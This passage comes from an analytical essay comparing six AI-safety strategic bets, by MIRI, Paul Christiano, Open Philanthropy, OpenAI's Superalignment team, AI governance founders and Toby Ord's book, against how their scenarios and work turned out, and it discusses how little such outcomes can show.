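| Reasoning under logical uncertainty | 3, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| How an agent can trust its successors | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
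| Limiting harm from imperfect systems | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Specifying human values | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

By its own assessment, MIRI met or exceeded its expectations in the three most abstract areas. It did worst in the two that deal most directly with an AI system's goals and the consequences of a flawed design. The assessment covers the published agenda, not the private programme that followed, but it shows that a group can meet its theoretical targets without getting much closer to a safe system.

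Outside assessments weren't a consistent guide either. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, published a critical review of MIRI's papers in 2016. One critic, commenting on MIRI's appeal, bet $1,000 at even odds that the next review would be no more favourable. He lost, and the winner had him give the money to MIRI.

After the failure, MIRI was no more hopeful about other people's alignment methods. It spent two years looking for a better plan, during which Yudkowsky published his "death with dignity" argument, and in 2023 it made policy and communication its main work. Its new objective was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI 2024). This was another bet on an unlikely scenario. The institute's chief executive wrote at the start of 2024 that such policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of looked worse.

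Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. MIRI spent about $7.1 million that year and planned to hire more communications and governance staff in 2026 while keeping a small amount of alignment research. Yudkowsky was still calling for an international treaty in 2026. One MIRI employee, speaking for himself, said that an ambitious research push had been the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing.

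Critics think MIRI should have learned more from what happened. In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy, one said that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to program a self-improving AI, had dismissed neural networks and had played down computing power. Another commenter defended MIRI's forecast of the outcome by comparing it to climate science, which can predict the climate of 2100 without predicting next month's weather. This is a fair defence of the warning about extinction but a weaker one of the research, because a new foundation for AI is useful only if somebody builds AI on it.

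### Christiano and known methods

Paul Christiano made nearly the opposite choice. In November 2016, he argued that alignment researchers should focus most on "prosaic" AGI, which people would build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. It might need only existing kinds of learning algorithms and far more computing power.

He chose this scenario mainly for how much difference work on it could make, since he said only that its probability was above 10%. Researchers could start immediately because they already had the methods they would be trying to make safe. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years, and he thought early AI was more likely to be prosaic.

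If prosaic AGI had exactly a 10% chance, it would need more than nine times the leverage of the alternatives to get most of the weight. Christiano's factor of ten would be just enough if prosaic AGI always came early and every other kind came late. That assumption is unrealistic, but he had another reason to focus on prosaic AGI, because he expected much of the work to be useful for other kinds.

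He also put a limit on how much researchers lose by having to guess. Suppose they don't know some detail of how AGI will work, and each possibility would need a completely different approach to alignment. If the most likely possibility has a 25% chance, they can work on that one and be right a quarter of the time. Knowing the answer in advance would therefore make their work at most four times as productive. In general, the limit is one divided by the probability of the most likely possibility. The same limit applies to anyone who plans for the most likely of several scenarios, as long as the work does no harm in the others.

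Christiano bet much of his career on this. According to Filan (2021), he finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center.

His scenario now looks close to right. The leading AI systems are large neural networks that companies train with gradient descent and enormous amounts of computing power. Some important parts are newer than his argument, including the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. His definition allowed for such new details, but AGI could still turn out to need a deeper change.

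The work has had mixed results. Christiano helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings, which became standard in the industry. But in a later comment on his 2016 argument, he said he didn't think anyone knew how to choose rewards that would make an AI carry out human wishes. So the scenario can come true even if the problem he wanted to solve remains unsolved.

Paul Christiano has remained more optimistic than MIRI about solving alignment. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he expects AI that resembles current systems to be easier to align than MIRI thinks. He also leans towards thinking safety problems are reasonably likely to be easy, since many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible.

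In 2016, he had also considered what to do if aligning prosaic AGI proved infeasible. He argued that strong evidence of this would be valuable because people would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. MIRI reached a similar policy for a different reason, after losing hope that technical work would be ready in time.

### Open Philanthropy's 10% chance

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, decided in 2016 to make AI risk a priority. Holden Karnofsky gave its forecast in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and put the chance of its arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He held the 10% figure with "moderate robustness" and was more confident that the chance was at least 1%.

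Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls the cause an outstanding philanthropic opportunity because the consequences could be enormous, but also sets out reservations about giving it such high priority. The decision to prioritize it was clearly based on leverage, because it didn't require the scenario to be likely.

A funder compares AI with other causes, as well as one arrival date with another. Suppose AI grants would achieve nothing unless transformative AI came within 20 years, by 2036. To match a grant to another cause with a certain benefit, an AI grant would have to do ten times as much good in that case if its probability were 10%, and a hundred times as much if it were 1%. In practice, the multiple was lower, because a trained researcher or a new research centre could still be useful after 2036.

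Open Philanthropy committed money and senior staff time. Its early grants included $5.5 million for a new centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and $1.1 million for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. It backed more than one approach to safety. It gave MIRI $500,000 despite having criticised its papers, a grant that the critic who lost the $1,000 bet described as partly a hedge against uncertainty about which approach was best. By 2020, its support for MIRI had grown to $4.38 million for the year.

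The 20 years don't end until 2036. Several forecasters quoted earlier now give much more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by then, and Ord gives about 20% for the next five years alone. This suggests that 10% wasn't too high, although the forecasters could all be wrong.

Open Philanthropy promised in 2016 to review its progress formally after about a year. In a later note defining transformative AI, it repeated its forecast of at least a 10% chance of such AI by 2036 and acknowledged that the forecast was very contentious. The funder has since backed the decision with far more money and plans to spend $1 billion on catastrophic risks in 2026. This funding shows continued confidence, but not how much the earlier grants reduced the risk.

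### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. It thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling it. OpenAI said it chose the harder target of aligning superintelligence, rather than roughly human-level AI, because it was very unsure how fast AI would develop. The company chose this target for its stakes and difficulty, since it didn't claim that superintelligence was likely by the 2027 deadline.

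The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it at large scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months into its four-year timeline, after both leaders resigned. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised 20%. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

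The end of the team is weak evidence against either the scenario or the method. The original deadline is still ahead, and AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in the same year. Leike still defends much the same plan at Anthropic. But the plan relied on the assumption that a company would keep setting aside scarce computing power for safety while it competed to sell products, and that assumption failed. Yudkowsky had warned about convenient assumptions of this kind.

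### Two bets on having more time

About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage advanced AI. This depended on having years to build the field before advanced AI arrived. There seems to be no public record of the odds he gave to AI arriving sooner, so he may not have chosen the work with a date in mind. He and the people who joined him mainly risked their careers.

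The results would have looked discouraging at first. FHI (2017), a quarterly update from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, mentioned an overview that had found slow growth in work on AI strategy, and described an attempt to recruit more people by suggesting practical ways to enter the field. By the earlier staff counts for non-technical safety work, which includes governance, four fifths of the growth up to September 2025 came after 2022.

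Ord says in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that many governments now want these specialists. This demand suggests that the field was ready when officials became interested, but it doesn't show that the specialists' advice has reduced the risk. If transformative AI had come in 2022, the field would have been a fifth of its 2025 size, with far less influence.

Ord's own bet was smaller. He spent years writing *The Precipice*, which came out in 2020, instead of doing quicker work. He hasn't said how likely he thought it was that AGI would come too soon for the book to matter.

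AGI didn't come too soon for people to read Ord's book and act on it. Ord writes in Forethought's essay that many people who work on the biggest risks have told him the book inspired them, and he considers it one of the best things he has done. But readers who changed nothing are less likely to tell him so, and some of those who were inspired might have entered the field anyway. His account therefore doesn't show that writing the book did more good than the quicker work would have done.

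### The six bets compared

The last two columns separate whether a scenario came about from whether the work succeeded.

| Bet | Assumption | Chosen for | Staked | Scenario by late 2026 | Work by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI, from 2013 | Safe AI needs new foundations, and developers will use them | Belief and leverage | Over $7 million a year at its peak | Developers still rely on gradient descent | Main programme abandoned in 2020 |
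| Christiano, 2016 | Known methods might lead to AGI | Leverage | Much of his career | Looks close to right | One method widely used, main problem unsolved |
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 | Leverage | Grants and senior staff time | Undecided until 2036 | Funding grew, effect on risk unknown |
| Superalignment, 2023 | Superintelligence possible within the decade | Stakes and difficulty | A promised 20% of computing power | Undecided | Team dissolved after ten months |
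| AI governance, about 2016 | Enough time to build a field | Not recorded | Careers | There was time | Field grew, effect on risk unknown |
| *The Precipice*, 2020 | Enough time for a book | Not recorded | Years of Ord's work | There was time | Readers joined the field, by Ord's account |

### How much the outcomes can show

Six cases are too few to compare success rates, and these six are well known partly because of how they turned out. People are more likely to write about a field that grew to hundreds of members than one that never attracted a second researcher. Failures are also easier to find when an organisation admits them, as MIRI did, so a candid group can look worse than one that quietly drops a project.

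A good bet can also lose. If six people each correctly gave their chosen scenario a 20% chance, and the scenarios were independent, there would be a 26% chance that none of the scenarios happened, even if all six people had chosen well. A careless planner, meanwhile, may get lucky.

The result of a single forecast can be nearly useless as evidence. Suppose one forecaster gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and another gave it 1%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by ten to one, but if it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 1.1 to one, because both expected it not to arrive. Open Philanthropy's critics will therefore have very little evidence that they were right if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2036.

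Any record written before transformative AI exists will favor bets on having more time. Every such bet settled so far has succeeded in that respect, while bets on early arrival have either failed or are still undecided. The record would probably look the same even if the risk of early arrival had been substantial. With a 5% chance of arrival each year, ten years would still pass without it about 60% of the time. The success of AI governance and *The Precipice* is therefore only slight evidence that people with similar plans today will have enough time.

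It is also hard to tell in advance which slow project deserves patience. MIRI stopped its main programme partly because progress was too slow for the time it thought was left. Somebody could have used the same argument to give up on AI governance in 2017. The difference seems obvious now because AI governance grew and MIRI's programme didn't recover. To see it at the time, a planner would have needed a reason to expect the governance field to grow faster, such as rising interest among governments.

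Even when a bet has clearly failed, it may be unclear which of its assumptions was wrong. Soares couldn't tell whether MIRI's theory or its execution was at fault, and the Superalignment team lost its leaders before anyone could test its plan. So neither outcome shows how much leverage the project had.

The cases are more useful for seeing what people could keep when a plan ended. MIRI kept its donors' support and its public voice, which it later used for policy work. Leike took his approach to another company. MIRI's specialised research was harder to reuse, and some of the people suited to it had to leave. This fits Greenblatt's point that trained people and general skills often stay valuable in other scenarios, though a few examples can't show how often.

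A better study would start from a list made before the results were known. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grants could serve as one, especially if the study also included rejected proposals. For each project, the reviewers would need the probability its founders gave to their scenario, what the founders expected to achieve in it and what would have made them stop. AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* shows that people can check old forecasts this way, but it didn't measure whether anyone's preparations had worked. Most of the projects described here left no such record, so their founders would have to recall their reasons after learning the result.
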